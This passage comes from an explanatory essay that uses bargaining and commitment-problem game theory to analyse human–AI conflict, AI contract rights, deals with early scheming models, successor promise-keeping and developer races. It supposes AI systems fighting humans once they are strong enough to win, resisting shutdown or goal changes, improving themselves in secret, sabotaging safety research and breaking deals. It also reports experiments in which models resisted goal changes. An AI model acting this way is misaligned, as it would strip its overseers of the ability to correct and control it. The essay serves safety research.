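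Humans also need to be able to check the cap. Suppose they believe there is a chance h that the system will improve in secret, which would make p₂ 0.3 instead of 0.7. The expected value of p₂ is then 0.7 − 0.4h, and they accept the deal only if h is at most 25%. If h is higher, they refuse the deal even when the system would have kept to the cap.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a similar conclusion about states that choose to build up their military power. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. But a state that can hide the investment may be tempted to build up in secret until it is too late for rivals to prevent it, and those rivals may strike without conclusive evidence. Self-training is also an investment that someone chooses to make, so the checks described in the previous section affect whether a deal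 is possible.

But uncertainty doesn't always lead to conflict. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states as estimating changes in power from past and present capabilities, whereas standard models assume that states foresee those changes. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict.

### Threats that stop working

A single condition covers both deterrence and trade. Let q be the system's chance of winning a conflict, W the value it places on winning, k its cost of fighting and V the value of continued cooperation. A system that follows its own interests keeps the peace as long as

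qW − k ≤ V

Deterrence lowers q or raises k, and trade raises V. If W is 100, k is 20 and V is 40, the system keeps the peace until its chance of winning exceeds 60%. If self-improvement also reduces the system's losses from fighting, so that k falls to 5, that threshold drops to 45%. Testers can try to estimate q and k, but both may change as the system improves.

A threat of shutdown deters a system only if the system expects to keep running when it behaves well. If people are going to shut it down whatever it does, V is close to zero, and with k at 20 it will fight once its chance of winning passes 20%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly argues that an AI may act immediately if it knows humans will act against it.

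Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to deter AI systems from conflict with people as the systems grow stronger. An off switch would help even if it worked only some of the time. So would a mechanism that cripples the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems much more than people. But the control that people want from an off switch gives a system reason to resist it. Goldstein observes that agreeing to one shifts power towards humans, so the agreement can run into the same commitment problem.

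### Contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal works through V. They assume that AI companies, which own their systems, will want to turn off or retrain any system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system with such goals has reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

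They argue that a legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily wouldn't solve this, because humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI systems became more capable. Such a right also helps one side only at the other's expense, whereas contracts can benefit both. For example, people might give a system computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce many small bargains like this, even though no court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. If AI systems can make contracts, hold property and sue, the expected value of future trade may exceed what either side could gain by attacking.

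Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights is meant for systems of intermediate power. They think rights make little difference to weak systems, which humans can control anyway, and none to a system so strong that it could win a conflict with humans with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trade.

A system in the middle range could use its earnings to buy computing power and data, improve itself and then no longer need the bargain. Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights, including a ban on systems directly improving their own capabilities without human oversight. Systems might also have to record how they use computing power and share copies of their operating weights. Penalties would depend on how far a violation moved the system towards uncontrollable power, because many violations would do no immediate harm.

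These penalties mostly take away money or permission to trade, so they deter a system that expects to need both for years, but not one that would need neither after one more improvement. The duty is therefore most useful against early, small violations, and later ones require physical or technical limits on access.

Salib and Goldstein expect rights to reduce the overall risk, partly because in their model a mid-range system without rights will almost certainly come into conflict with humans. If developers could keep such a system from growing stronger by restricting its access, that conflict would be less certain and the case for rights would be weaker. They accept that rights could make things worse by delaying a conflict until the system is much stronger.

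### Deals with early misaligned models

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes bargains with systems that are still too weak to take over. It defines a schemer as a misaligned model that acts strategically and secretly undermines safety work. A schemer is "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, either by itself or through a successor that shares its goals.

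In the central example, the developer gives money to a foundation that represents the model's interests. In return, the model shows how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging research and reports the security flaws it knows about. Most of the money stays invested until people have better tools for checking whether the model complied.

This changes who has the commitment problem. The early model is the declining side because it expects more capable models to replace it. Its chance of winning a fight is too small to make fighting worthwhile, but to make a deal it has to trust humans to pay after it has given up its secrets. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will pay, they have to offer twice as much, although Redwood Research notes that implausibly large offers may reduce trust. A record of kept promises and an independent foundation may help more than larger offers.

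*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests favouring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which avoids part of the problem. For example, if a model reports a security flaw, the developer could pay it as soon as engineers confirm the flaw. Such a deal doesn't depend on what either side will be able to do next year.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they are both uncertain about the future. Two parties who don't know which of them will become powerful may both want to promise the loser a share. Once they know, the winner has no reason to make that promise. They therefore have to agree before they know, but the winner must still keep the promise after becoming powerful, which is the commitment problem again.

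### Whether a successor keeps the promise

If an AI system changes its weights or trains a replacement, someone has to decide whether the new version is bound by the old one's promises. A statute could make it legally bound, just as a company remains bound by its contracts after all its managers have left. But this only helps while a court can impose a penalty that the new version has reason to avoid. Without one, whether it keeps the promises depends on its own goals.

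According to a well-known argument, the new version of a system that modifies itself would have the same goals as the old one. The system judges a possible change by its current goals, and a successor with other goals would probably do less to achieve them, so the system has reason to avoid creating one. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way by design, judging every rewrite by its current utility function. Salib and Goldstein also cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

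The argument shows what a consistent, far-sighted system would try to do, but not that it would succeed. Redwood Research asks why a model would succeed in aligning its successor when its own developers failed to align it, especially if the model had to work in secret and with less feedback. The model may also not know what it would value after more thought, so it may have no clear goals to pass on. If it mainly cares about its own survival or well-being, a successor with the same kind of self-interest would not serve that goal. Developers can also change the training data between models, which makes a successor even less likely to inherit its predecessor's goals.

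The self-improvement experiments described earlier don't show whether a system's goals or promises survive when it changes itself, because they selected changes by test scores and didn't check for this. A model may even forget that it made a promise. Redwood Research prefers to make a model remember a deal by training it on documents about the deal. But later updates can erase most of what a model learned this way, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, unless the training repeats the old material.

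Preserving a model's goals perfectly would not be enough to make its promises reliable either. Suppose a model agrees to a deal because it is too weak to get what it wants by force, and its successor has the same goals but is strong enough. The successor will break the deal because force now serves those goals better. In Fearon's model, motives stay constant and the bargain still fails. The promise is safer if the successor also inherits the goal of keeping promises. Redwood Research thinks some misaligned models might have partly moral reasons of this kind for preferring deals, but nobody can yet verify that a particular model does.

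A practical agreement would have to treat an AI as a new party after each significant modification. People could withhold the remaining payments until they had tested the new version, and require it to accept the terms before giving it the access the old version had. Redwood Research's central deal relies less on a successor's promise, because the early model's help is meant to let people detect and control a dangerous successor.

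### When two parties can each start the process

Developers face a similar problem with each other. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models two parties that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it gives a party a benefit of 1 and exposes both parties to expected damage r. One party's benefit doesn't help or harm the other. If the risks add up, the results are:

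- neither starts, and both get 0
- one starts, and gets 1 − r while the other gets −r
- both start, and each gets 1 − 2r

Conitzer works through three values of r. When r is 1/4, both parties start and are better off for it. When r is 3/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start they get −1/2 each instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. When r is 3/2, starting harms the party that does it, so neither starts.

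The result changes if a second process adds no danger, because either every such process would end in disaster or none would. With r at 3/2, a party that expects the other to hold back should also hold back. But if it expects the other to start, it should start too, because it faces the same damage either way and gets the benefit only by starting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may do so if the other already does.

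Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two cases. The middle row of the table shows the same reasoning for a second process that adds half as much damage as the first.

| Damage added by a second process | Both start and gain | Both start and lose | Each does what it expects the other to do | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 0.5 | r from 0.5 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
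| Half as much | r below 0.67 | r from 0.67 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| None | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties, because each party gains by cheating even if it is sure the other will comply. In a stag hunt, each party wants to comply if the other does, so good evidence of the other's restraint may be enough. Fearon thought two states should be able to solve a pure stag hunt by communicating. That may be too optimistic here, because each party has to convince the other that it isn't secretly running the process.

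The model is deliberately simple and assumes that both parties suffer the same damage, that they choose once, and that starting is a single clear decision. Conitzer notes that in practice there may be no clear moment of decision unless people define a red line. Nobody knows the value of r, and the parties may disagree about it. A developer that believes r is 0.4 will start even if its rival correctly believes that r is 3.

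The model also leaves out the shift in power. If one party's improved AI would let it dominate a rival that held back, the rival has an extra reason to start improving its own AI, or to attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states in this position and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

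*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence as a one-time choice by two players, but notes that in a longer game a pause may be rational only until another month of safety work is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. Two countries could then agree on the risks, both pause in good faith, and still reach a point where each expects the other to restart.
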